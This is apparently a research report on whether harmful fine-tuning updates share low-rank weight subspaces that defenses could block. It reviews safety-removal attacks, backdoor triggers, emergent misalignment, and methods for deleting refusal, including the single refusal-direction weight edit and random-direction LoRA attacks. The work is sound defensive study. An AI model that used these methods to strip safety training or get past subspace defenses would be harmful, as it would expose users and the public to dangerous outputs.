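# Do harmful fine-tuning updates share a low-rank subspace that defenses could target?

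## What would it mean for harmful updates to share a subspace?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a task, a style or an organization's own data. It can also damage the model by undoing the training that makes a chat model refuse dangerous requests, planting a hidden trigger, or changing the character that the model presents in all its answers. Several research groups have built defenses on the conjecture that the weight changes behind this damage lie along a few shared directions, which a defender could block without affecting ordinary learning. For example, *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) projects a fine-tuning update onto directions computed from the difference between a model's safety-trained weights and its original ones.

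The conjecture bundles several claims that can come apart. Separating them takes a little linear algebra.

### Weight updates and implants

A language model stores what it has learned in matrices of numbers called weights. Each matrix W multiplies a vector of activations a (the numbers that represent the text at that point in the network) to produce the layer's output, Wa. Fine-tuning changes W slightly, and the weight update, ΔW, is the new matrix minus the old one. Because the multiplication is linear, the update adds exactly one term, ΔW·a, to the layer's output for a given input. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this fact to build a method for monitoring fine-tuned models.

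Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. Many of the experiments on harmful fine-tuning instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer numbers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original matrix and trained two thin ones, B with r columns and A with r rows, using their product BA as the update. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and r = 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million. Very small values of r worked surprisingly well. On a task of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 reached 73.4% accuracy with r = 1 and 73.5% with r = 64 when LoRA adapted two types of attention matrix. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small r to be enough for every task, and gave training in a new language as a likely exception.

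A LoRA update trained with r = 16 has rank at most 16 whatever the training data contained, so its low rank is not evidence about harmful training in particular.

Three unwanted results of fine-tuning matter for the conjecture, and "implant" serves here as the common name for them.

Safety removal makes a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, a harmless general instruction dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes of seven chat models, with a median rise of 22 percentage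 points in harmful compliance. Datasets for narrow tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 26 points, so a single run is weak evidence about a defense.

A backdoor is unwanted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. One model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined refuses malicious prompts as a safe model would, but complies when the prompt includes a secret string.

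A persona shift changes how a model behaves on topics far from its training data. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappears when the training data present the same code as material for a security course.

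### Directions in a matrix

Consider a toy update ΔW with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, the strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value. It multiplies the input's component along v by σ and outputs the result along u. The toy update has two pieces. The strong one, with σ = 9, is the matrix whose four entries all equal 4.5. The weak one, with σ = 1, has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their sum is the original matrix. The input and output directions are both along (1, 1) for the strong piece and both along (1, −1) for the weak piece. They coincide only because the toy matrix is symmetric, and in a real update they usually differ.

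The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. The toy update therefore has rank 2, but one piece is much stronger than the other. Researchers measure how much each piece contributes using energy, the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, written ‖ΔW‖² (the squared Frobenius norm). The toy update's energy is 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 = 82, which also equals 9² + 1², the sum of the squared strengths. The stronger piece accounts for 81 of the 82 units, or 98.8%. People who call a fine-tuning update low-rank often use the term more loosely, to mean that a few directions describe the update almost exactly, even if hundreds of weak ones remain.

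A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. The single direction (1, 1) spans a line, and sixteen independent directions span a 16-dimensional subspace. Projection splits an update ΔW into the part inside a subspace and the part outside, and keeps one of the two. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the inside part is QQᵀΔW and the outside part is ΔW − QQᵀΔW.

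Suppose a second toy update has rows (3, 1) and (1, −1). Projecting its outputs onto the diagonal (1, 1) that dominated the first update gives the inside part, with rows (2, 0) and (2, 0). The remainder is the outside part, with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A defender would keep the outside part if they thought the diagonal was harmful, or the inside part if they thought it was safe. Both kinds of defense exist, and they use the same algebra.

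### How much sharing counts as sharing

The share of energy that a projection keeps is the energy of the inside part divided by the energy of the whole update:

energy kept = ‖QQᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

For the second toy update, the share is 8/12, or 0.67. A random update, with its energy spread evenly over d dimensions, would keep an average share of k/d in any k-dimensional subspace. Here k = 1 and d = 2, so the expected share is already 0.5, and 0.67 is weaker evidence of a link between the two updates than it may seem. The share of energy kept is therefore hard to interpret without k and d. In a 4096-dimensional space, a 16-dimensional subspace should catch about 0.4% of a random update's energy, and a 2048-dimensional one should catch half.

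Energy also measures a direction's size, which is a poor guide to its importance. In the backdoored model described above, Zhong and Raghunathan found a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. It ranked twelfth by strength in the update to one attention matrix of an early layer. A defender who looked only at the top few directions would have missed it.

Often the question is how two updates relate to each other, and then the natural measure is subspace overlap. Take the strongest k₁ directions of one update as the columns of Q₁ and the strongest k₂ of the other as the columns of Q₂. The overlap is

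overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Each entry of Q₁ᵀQ₂ is the cosine of the angle between a direction from the first set and one from the second. Adding the squared entries gives the total agreement, and dividing by the smaller dimension puts the score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when they are identical or one contains the other. Hu and colleagues used it to compare LoRA runs of different rank. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applies it to safety training under the name mode subspace overlap.

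The chance level follows from one fact: the squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. The matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ has k₁k₂ entries, so its expected energy is k₁k₂/d, and division by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ leaves

chance overlap = max(k₁, k₂) / d

For two 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4096-dimensional space, the total overlap expected by chance is 256/4096 = 0.0625. Dividing by 16 gives about 0.004, so a measured overlap of 0.2 would be about fifty times chance. If one of the subspaces had 1,024 dimensions, chance alone would produce 0.25, and a measured overlap of 0.2 would be below chance.

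Real measurements tend to fall between the extremes. Nadaf compared four-dimensional subspaces from different subject areas inside a 5120-dimensional space of activations. Random subspaces of that size would have an average overlap of 4/5120, or 0.00078. The measured average was 0.513, which is 657 times as much. This is strong evidence of common structure, but an overlap of 0.513 also corresponds to an average angle of roughly 45 degrees, so a filter based on one subspace would let much of the other through.

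The formula for chance can also make a result look stronger than it is, because real updates come from the same model and processing steps and may resemble each other for that reason alone. Nadaf ran a related sharing measure on matched random adapters and got 0.11, compared with 0.014 from the formula. A matched control, which repeats the whole procedure with random or unrelated directions, is therefore safer than the formula alone.

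It would also help to know how much two runs on the same task overlap, as an upper reference point. Hu and colleagues trained the same model on the same task at rank 8 and at rank 64, and the two runs shared only a one-dimensional subspace with a similarity score above 0.5. If two successful runs on one task differ in most of their directions, then modest overlap between updates for two different harms is weak evidence against a shared subspace.

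Two technical choices can change the answer. The first is whether to compare input or output directions. SVD gives both for each update, and overlap in one does not imply overlap in the other. Hu and colleagues compared input directions, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared output directions. The second is whether to compare LoRA updates by their subspaces or by the entries of their trained factors B and A. Comparing entries is unreliable because different factors can produce the same update. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) explains that, for any invertible matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. Two runs can therefore produce the same update, with the same subspaces, from very different factors.

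### Weight space and activation space

In this literature, "direction" can mean a way for the weights to change (a direction in weight space) or a way for the model's internal state to vary as it processes text (a direction in activation space). The term ΔW·a connects the two only loosely, because an update's effect depends on which activations reach it. The toy update moves the output by (9, 9) when the activation is (1, 1), but by only (1, −1) when the activation is (1, −1), which has the same length. Even a strong weight direction has no effect if no activation excites it.

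One family of defenses uses the null space of a set of safety-relevant prompts, meaning the input directions that their activations leave unused. A weight change that acts only on those directions cannot alter the outputs for those prompts.

Similar activation shifts are even weaker evidence of similar weight updates than the reverse. A given shift in activations can come from changes to different matrices, or from changes spread over several layers, so two fine-tunes may shift a model's activations in the same way through weight updates with little in common. In Nadaf's experiments, removing a persona subspace from the activations throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, left the rate at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without any filter. The two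 interventions trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison is imperfect, but each had its own control and the contrast is very large. Evidence that fine-tunes share an activation subspace is therefore not enough to justify a defense that edits weights.

### Four claims a defender needs

For a defense to block harm by blocking directions, and to do so at an acceptable price, four things have to be true:

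1. Low rank: a few directions describe each harmful update, or at least the part of it that does the harm.
2. Sharing: different harmful updates use the same few directions.
3. Specificity: benign updates do not need those directions.
4. Necessity: training cannot reach the harm without them.

Each can hold while the next one fails.

Harmful updates can each have low rank without sharing a subspace. For example, two backdoors could each be a rank-one update of the form σuvᵀ, with the first pushing the layer's output along coordinate 1 and the second along coordinate 2. Their overlap would be zero. A 4096-dimensional output space has room for 4,096 such backdoors, no two of which overlap. A defender who blocked a thousand of them would lose nearly a quarter of the space and still be vulnerable to the others.

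In real models, it is easy to find harmful updates that share a subspace with benign updates as well as with each other. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares the updates from six backdoor attacks with the update from benign fine-tuning, in models that take both images and text. Most of the angles between matched directions were below 30 degrees, a squared cosine above 0.75. Updates this close to the same benign update must also be fairly close to each other, so a search for directions the backdoors share would succeed, but it would mostly find directions used for the ordinary task. Blocking those would also block the learning the user wanted. According to the paper, a backdoor takes over a few of the task's directions and adds no new ones, so a defender has a much smaller target to find.

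A subspace can be specific to harmful updates without being necessary for harm, and this gap is harder to see because finished updates don't reveal it. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse equals 3x + y, where x and y are two trainable weights, and the model refuses as long as the total is above zero. The total starts at 6. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its influence, so harmful fine-tuning lowers x by 1.8 and y by 0.6, and 90% of the update's energy lies along x. Suppose every harmful run looks like this and no benign task changes x. Freezing x still wouldn't prevent the harm, because training could lower y by 6 instead. The weights would have to move about three times as far, so the block would make the attack somewhat harder. The harmful runs all relied mainly on x because that was the shortest way to stop the model from refusing, but other ways existed.

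These claims require different kinds of evidence. A researcher can test for low rank and sharing by measuring finished updates with SVD and the overlap score. Testing necessity requires an intervention, in which the researcher blocks the directions, trains again on harmful data, and sees whether the harm returns. Blocking a random subspace of equal size serves as the control. Testing specificity also requires an intervention, because a benign run may use a direction it doesn't need. The researcher therefore checks whether benign training still succeeds with the directions blocked.

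Ponkshe and colleagues set out two criteria for a "safety subspace". Safety-relevant updates should lie mostly inside it, and unrelated task updates should barely overlap with it and should not affect safety when projected onto it. These criteria correspond closely to sharing and specificity. A subspace could meet both and still fail as a defense, as in the x and y example.

### Three defenders

How much of this a defender needs depends on what the defender controls.

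A fine-tuning provider trains a model on data that customers upload, then returns the tuned model or access to it. In the threat model of *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026), the attacker may submit an entirely harmful dataset, but the provider controls the optimization and every parameter update. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the provider fully controls the process, and it sorts existing defenses by whether they harden the model before fine-tuning, steer the training run, or repair the result. With this control, the provider can inspect the data, log gradients and activations at every step, and run harmful and benign reference fine-tunes for comparison. It can also project each update, confine it to a null space, or hold activations in place. For such defenses, the shared subspace has to be necessary for harm only in training runs that the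 provider carries out itself. This is an advantage because customers may have little control over those runs. In the service that Qi and colleagues attacked, customers could adjust only the number of passes over the data.

One prominent provider, OpenAI, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one as of May 7, 2026, and the platform's remaining customers cannot create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

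The second defender is a recipient who downloads a tuned model and its base model but gets no training data. This is common. By July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 public fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone. A recipient can compute ΔW exactly, decompose it, and monitor how activations align with its strongest directions while the model runs. Using 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, Zhong and Raghunathan flagged 93% to 100% of completions that used a backdoor, with a false-positive rate below 1%. But the recipient is too late to prevent harmful training, and detection alone does not restore safety, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. To remove the harmful behavior, the recipient has to edit the weights or activations, and low rank and specificity within that one update may be enough for this. Sharing matters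 only if the recipient wants to use suspect directions identified in other models. Necessity matters less because training is over, unless the attacker anticipated the removal and trained the model to withstand it.

A developer who releases open weights has the hardest task. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that after release the developer can no longer observe how people use the model, and one maliciously tuned copy can spread to many users. The developer can study harmful updates in advance, using its own base and aligned weights, but it can block them only through the weights it releases. *LoX* (2025) rules out constraining the training run, because an attacker who writes the training code can ignore the constraints, and repairing the model afterward, because an attacker has no reason to apply the repair. This developer would need necessity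 in its strongest form, holding for any optimizer, any amount of data and any choice of which weights to train. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) regards that as out of reach, since enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards. The remaining practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. By that standard, even freezing x in the toy example would have some value, and the quantity to measure is how much longer the detour is.

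## Does a low intrinsic dimension or gradient rank imply a shared subspace?

Two older findings make a shared harmful subspace sound plausible. A language model can learn a new task even when training adjusts only a few hundred numbers, and the gradient at any training step tends to concentrate in a few directions.

Two papers on harmful fine-tuning draw opposite conclusions from the result about the few hundred numbers. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to argue that the signal for safe behavior lies in a compact subspace. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason why attackers can get around a blocked subspace. The interpretation in *Safety Anchor* is closer to what the result means.

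### Training in a random subspace

A network with D weights can normally move in D independent directions during training. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, confined training to a random d-dimensional subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training changes only z. Li and colleagues retrained with larger and larger d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and they called that d the task's intrinsic dimension. For one network with 199,210 weights, the task of recognizing handwritten digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 750.

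The measured intrinsic dimension depends a good deal on the 90% threshold. When Li and colleagues required full performance instead, it varied widely and sometimes came close to D.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, brought the method to language models. For RoBERTa-Large, a dense random matrix with d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes to store, so they used a structured random projection that doesn't require storing the full matrix. They also used a few of the d numbers to scale each layer's share of the update. Their two main tasks were MRPC, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (about 3,700 training examples), and QQP, judging the same for pairs of questions (about 363,000).

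| Model | Intrinsic dimension on MRPC | Intrinsic dimension on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The models in the table are small by current standards, with hundreds of millions of weights at most, and the tasks are unrelated to harm. Two trends are more relevant today than the numbers themselves. Across a wider set of models, those with more weights tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of downstream tasks kept falling as pretraining went on.

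### Why a low value means many solutions

The 207 directions in the table, in which RoBERTa-Large learned about paraphrases, were chosen at random, so they aren't special. Another random set of 207 would probably work too, even though the two subspaces would barely overlap. In a model with 300 million weights, the overlap expected by chance is 207/300,000,000, less than one in a million.

Li and colleagues explain why with a toy problem. In a list of 1,000 numbers, the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. The lists that satisfy these ten conditions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the remaining 1,000 − 990 = 10, which is low because the solution set has so many dimensions.

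Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, made this idea precise by defining the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. They proved that for a flat set, the probability jumps from zero to one at exactly that d. Under the strict definition, any bounded set of solutions gets the maximum value, D, however simple it is. They therefore suggest a tolerance for practical use, which the 90% threshold already provides.

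Larger networks have even more solutions. Li and colleagues compared 20 digit-recognition networks whose weight counts varied by a factor of 24. Their intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every added weight added a dimension to the set of solutions.

The lower the intrinsic dimension of a harmful task, the more directions a defender who doesn't know which ones matter has to block. In the toy problem, such a defender would have to block 991 of the 1,000 directions before a solution became impossible. If the intrinsic dimension were 100, blocking 901 would be enough. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't support the universal weight subspace hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on different tasks end up using common directions. Support for that hypothesis has to come from the finished weights.

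A defender who knows which direction to block can do much better. Suppose the defender blocks the single direction that raises the first hundred numbers equally. The sum of those numbers can then never change, so the problem has no solution unless the sum was right at the start. A problem with many solutions can therefore still depend on a single direction, although having many solutions makes this less likely.

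### What a block costs when harm is linear

The derivation below works out how close a block must come to that perfect case to be useful. It is original to this report and assumes that the model's behavior changes linearly with its weights.

Write the whole weight update as one long list of numbers, Δ. Suppose harm requires the update to raise some score, such as the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests, by an amount c. With g as the gradient of that score, the condition is

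g·Δ = c

The shortest update that meets it points along g and has length c/‖g‖.

Now a defender blocks a subspace S, so that Δ has to be orthogonal to S. Split g into the part inside S and the part outside, g_out. The inside part no longer contributes anything, which leaves g_out·Δ = c. The shortest remaining update points along g_out, and its length is

c / ‖g_out‖

If S contains a fraction f of the squared norm of g, then the part of g outside S has norm ‖g_out‖ = √(1 − f)·‖g‖. Blocking S therefore multiplies the length of the shortest harmful update by 1/√(1 − f).

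| Share of g's squared norm in S | Length of the shortest harmful update | Steps of plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99.99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no such update | no progress |

The 90% row corresponds to the model whose tendency to refuse equals 3x + y, with x frozen. The number of steps grows faster than the length because the attacker has farther to go and each step is shorter. That holds only at a fixed learning rate, which an attacker may be able to raise. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, removes much of the extra delay by rescaling its steps.

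Even if a block removes 99% of the harmful gradient, fine-tuning can still follow the rest. The block is complete only while the gradient lies entirely inside S, and the curvature of the loss can give it a component outside S as training proceeds.

The formula also shows how much the choice of subspace matters. A defender who picked directions at random would have to block 99% of them to make harmful updates ten times as long, and benign updates would become ten times as long too. If a few chosen directions held 99% of the harmful gradient and 1% of a benign one, blocking them would lengthen the harmful update just as much, but the benign one by only half a percent.

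Real models are not linear, and the linear approximation gets worse as the update gets longer. This can help either the defender or the attacker. An update ten times longer might ruin the model's other abilities before it made the model harmful, which would help the defender. Or the gradient might grow along the way, so the attacker would need a shorter update than the linear approximation implies.

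### A large share of the gradient can be useless

By this formula, a defender should look for a small subspace that holds nearly all of the harmful gradient. At least in ordinary training, a small subspace can hold nearly all of the gradient. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found such subspaces using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a classifier with k classes, the loss curves much more sharply in about k directions than in the rest. In small image classifiers with ten classes, they found that the share of the gradient's squared norm in the ten sharpest directions started low and quickly rose to nearly 1 during training.

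The subspace was also fairly stable. After about a hundred steps, the ten sharpest directions at any point overlapped substantially with the ten sharpest much later, while the next ten soon lost their overlap. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

Later experiments that removed one part of each update and continued training contradicted this. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the loss stops falling when only the part in the sharp directions is kept, but falls as in ordinary training when that part is removed, even though it makes up most of the gradient. Removing it is less reliable as a complete replacement for ordinary training, because networks trained this way from the first step often became unstable at larger learning rates.

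The largest part of a gradient can contribute little to reducing the loss. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½(100x² + y²), which curves much more sharply along x than along y. At x = 0.03 and y = 1, the gradient is (3, 1), so 90% of its squared norm lies along x. But training along x alone could remove only 0.045 of the total loss of 0.545, or 8%, while training along y alone could remove the other 92%.

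Blocking x makes y move hardly any farther, although the linear formula predicts a path about three times as long. The formula fails because it treats the gradient as constant, but the gradient along x disappears once x has moved by 0.03.

In real training the steep part of the gradient doesn't disappear, because each step uses a small random batch of examples. The noise from this sampling keeps pushing the weights off the valley floor, and the steep walls turn each small displacement into a large gradient. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed this for high-dimensional quadratic losses in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*. They found that if the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in the others, there is a range of step sizes for which steps confined to those sharp directions raise the expected loss, while steps confined to the remaining directions lower it.

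Even if a defender finds 99% of a harmful gradient in a few directions, those could be directions in which the loss is steep but fine-tuning makes little lasting progress. Blocking them might barely hinder the attacker.

Some subspaces are needed for training, though. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) examines how a network's final weights respond to small changes in its initial weights, and sorts directions by the size of the response. Training confined to the largest group of directions, the "bulk", made no progress until the subspace had around 4,000 dimensions. Training worked well in a subspace of about 300 dimensions from outside the bulk. So solutions are abundant in random subspaces, but not in every subspace a researcher might construct. However, the network was learning an ordinary task, so blocking the directions it needed would have blocked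 ordinary learning.

### How low-rank is the gradient for refusal?

Most of these experiments used small networks, and none of them involved safety. Zhang and colleagues measured gradients for refusal in chat models, in a study of how little it takes to repair a damaged model.

They first fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples. They then trained each one for ten passes on a single example, chosen by an algorithm from 256 candidates, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful fine-tuning raised the share of malicious instructions the model failed to refuse from 1.5% to 95.5%, and training on the single example lowered it to 0.0%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share rose from 12.1% to 98.8%, then fell to 10.0%. This repair did almost no damage to useful skills. A Llama model that had learned to write database queries from a dataset with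 100 harmful examples mixed in scored 97.3 on that task before the repair and 97.1 after it.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues applied SVD to the gradient that the refusal example produces in each weight matrix. The top 20 directions held 86% of the energy in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen. For each of three different refusal examples, the gradient's output directions overlapped with those of the whole batch of safety examples, with scores between 0.75 and 0.94. A correction built from only the top 20 directions restored refusal.

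The rank is low partly because the text is short. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of T rank-one terms, one per token, so its rank is at most T. A short question and a one-line refusal contain far fewer than 4,096 tokens, and any other text that short would also give a low-rank gradient. The natural control is a harmless example of the same length, but Zhang and colleagues give energy figures only for safety gradients.

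The overlap scores are also hard to judge without knowing how many directions the batch gradient contributed. A batch of 256 examples contains thousands of tokens, so its gradient could span many dimensions. If it spanned 3,000 of 4,096, chance alone would give an overlap score of 0.73.

The repairs are better evidence that different refusals push a model in similar directions. In Llama 2, a single refusal about malware cut the failure rate from 95.2% to 16.4%, and the refusals from the ten other categories did at least as well. If each kind of request needed its own correction, a refusal about one kind would be unlikely to help with all of them.

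Zhang and colleagues put the "intrinsic dimension" of safety below 20, but they count the strongest directions of a known gradient, whereas the measure that Li and colleagues defined counts random directions. Twenty well-chosen directions can be enough for a task that needs hundreds of random ones. The result is also about restoring refusal in a damaged model. Zhang and colleagues describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the harmful gradients, which would link restoring refusal to removing it. But being able to restore refusal with few directions doesn't show that fine-tuning can remove it in only one way.

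### From one gradient to a whole training run

A gradient gives the direction in which a small step from a particular set of weights changes the loss fastest. A defender can use gradients to see which directions a harmful fine-tuning run is likely to take first.

The rank of each gradient is a poor guide to the rank of the finished update. With plain gradient descent, the update is the sum of the gradients at every step, multiplied by the learning rate. If every gradient has rank 20 and uses the same 20 directions, the update also has rank 20, but if the directions keep changing, a few hundred steps could raise its rank to the full 4,096. Adam can also raise the rank of a single step, because it rescales each entry of the matrix separately.

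Even at a single point in training, many of the gradient directions may reflect the particular data sampled. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, split a single training batch for a 160-million-parameter language model in two and found the 128 strongest gradient directions of each half. On average, only about 39 of the 128 were reproducible. The two subspaces were 0.73 of the maximum distance apart, nearly as far as the subspace moved (0.74) over the short interval of training after which some memory-saving optimizers recompute it. Averaging over more data did not fix the problem, because no clear gap in strength separated the weaker directions.

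Thomas studied gradients from general pretraining, and a narrow set of refusals may well give a more stable subspace. But a defender can check this with little compute by estimating the harmful subspace twice from separate samples, and then keep only the directions that appear both times.

Most importantly, a gradient can't show how the optimizer would update the model if the directions it normally uses were unavailable. Finding out requires training the model with those directions blocked.

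### Harmful training in random directions

Lu and colleagues did this with an extreme version of LoRA. They gave each weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B a rank-one update BA, where A is a single row and B a single column. They filled A with random numbers and froze it, so training could change only B. Ordinary LoRA can adjust A to find a useful input direction, but here each matrix kept its random one.

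The attack succeeded in all eight trials, each with a new random A. In every trial, an automatic classifier judged more than 65% of the model's responses to 1,000 unseen malicious requests to be harmful. In the main experiments, ordinary LoRA with rank 16 reached 67.8% after training on a dataset that was one-tenth harmful. Lu and colleagues used the result to motivate Safety Bottleneck Regularization, a defense that constrains activations instead of weights.

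This is fairly strong evidence that usable input directions are common. Eight successes in eight trials imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 69% of random choices would work, so a defense cannot rely on harmful training needing a rare input direction.

However, an update limited to rank one in every matrix can still have many adjustable numbers. B has one entry for each of the matrix's outputs. The seven matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B have 43,008 outputs in total, and the model has 32 layers, so the attack could adjust 1,376,256 numbers. That is about 0.02% of the model's weights, but nearly 1,800 times as many numbers as RoBERTa-Large needed for QQP. The experiment shows that the intrinsic dimension of safety removal is probably below 1.4 million, and it could be far lower.

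Lu and colleagues also found that the eight updates were almost orthogonal, with cosines below 0.01, and concluded that there are many independent routes to harm. But the random rows guarantee cosines this low. The cosine between two rank-one updates is the product of the cosine between their A's and the cosine between their B's. Random rows with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, and averaging over many matrices shrinks it further. The eight runs could therefore have learned exactly the same B and still looked orthogonal. They may all have pushed the model's outputs the same way, and a defense that blocks output directions might have stopped all eight.

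The runs may not have avoided the harmful input directions. For an activation a, the update adds B(A·a) to the layer's output, and each random row of A has a small component along every direction. Suppose a 16-dimensional input subspace held 99% of the harmful gradient's squared norm. Only 0.4% of a random A's squared norm would lie in that subspace, but on average 99% of the squared gradient that reached B would come through that component.

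Lu and colleagues offer a proof that random directions would also defeat a defense that blocks a small subspace. They show that a random A almost surely leaves some change to B that lowers the harmful loss, and they argue that this stays true after the block because the blocked subspace is much smaller than the whole space. As they acknowledge, the guarantee covers only a small first step. It also holds only if part of the gradient lies outside the blocked subspace, which counting dimensions can't establish. In the toy problem with ten sums, blocking one direction out of 1,000 was enough.

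A small change to the experiment would test whether the suspected harmful subspace is necessary. The researcher would remove each random A's component in that subspace, train again, and compare the results with runs that remove a random subspace of the same dimension instead. If the linear picture held and the suspected subspace contained 99% of the gradient, removing it would make the required updates about ten times as large in norm as removing a random subspace would.

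## How few directions does it take to remove a model's safety training?

Deleting one direction from a chat model's weights can stop it from refusing harmful requests, which shows that a low-rank change is enough to remove safety training. A defender, however, has to find and undo the change that fine-tuning actually makes. One piece of evidence about that change is that deleting two directions from a harmful fine-tuning update can make the damaged model refuse again.

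### A few directions are enough

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest part of a model they could delete to stop it from refusing while leaving its other abilities intact. They recorded each layer's outputs as Llama 2 chat models refused harmful requests, then used SVD to rank the output directions by how much of those outputs each accounted for. They did the same for ordinary instructions. Then they deleted the strongest refusal directions from the weights, keeping any part that overlapped with the strongest directions for ordinary instructions.

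The deletion had to spare the shared part to preserve accuracy. When Wei and colleagues deleted the whole of the strongest refusal direction, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks fell from 0.58 to 0.38. When they spared the 96 strongest ordinary directions, deleting six refusal directions left accuracy at 0.58. The model then failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests in normal use, and 97% when the prompt ended in a string of characters designed to defeat refusal. Deleting fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions, about 2.5%, severely damaged safety with little loss of accuracy. In a similar search over individual weights, deleting fewer than 3% of them was enough.

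The same year, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported a much smaller edit. The edit changes the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones gives a single vector, r. Removing the activations' component along r, at every layer and every position in the text, made chat models comply with harmful requests, while adding r made them refuse harmless ones.

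The removal can also be written as a change to the weights. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. To keep the residual stream free of any component along r̂, it is enough to stop every matrix that writes to the stream from producing one:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

This is the projection from the toy example in the first section, applied to the original weights instead of an update. r̂ᵀW is a single row, so the change to each matrix is a column times a row and has rank one. The same r̂ is used for every matrix, so one vector determines the whole edit.

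Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Refusal fell from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. But one direction does not account for everything about refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals to do things the model cannot do, and finds a distinct direction for each. Several components of refusal remained after one was removed.

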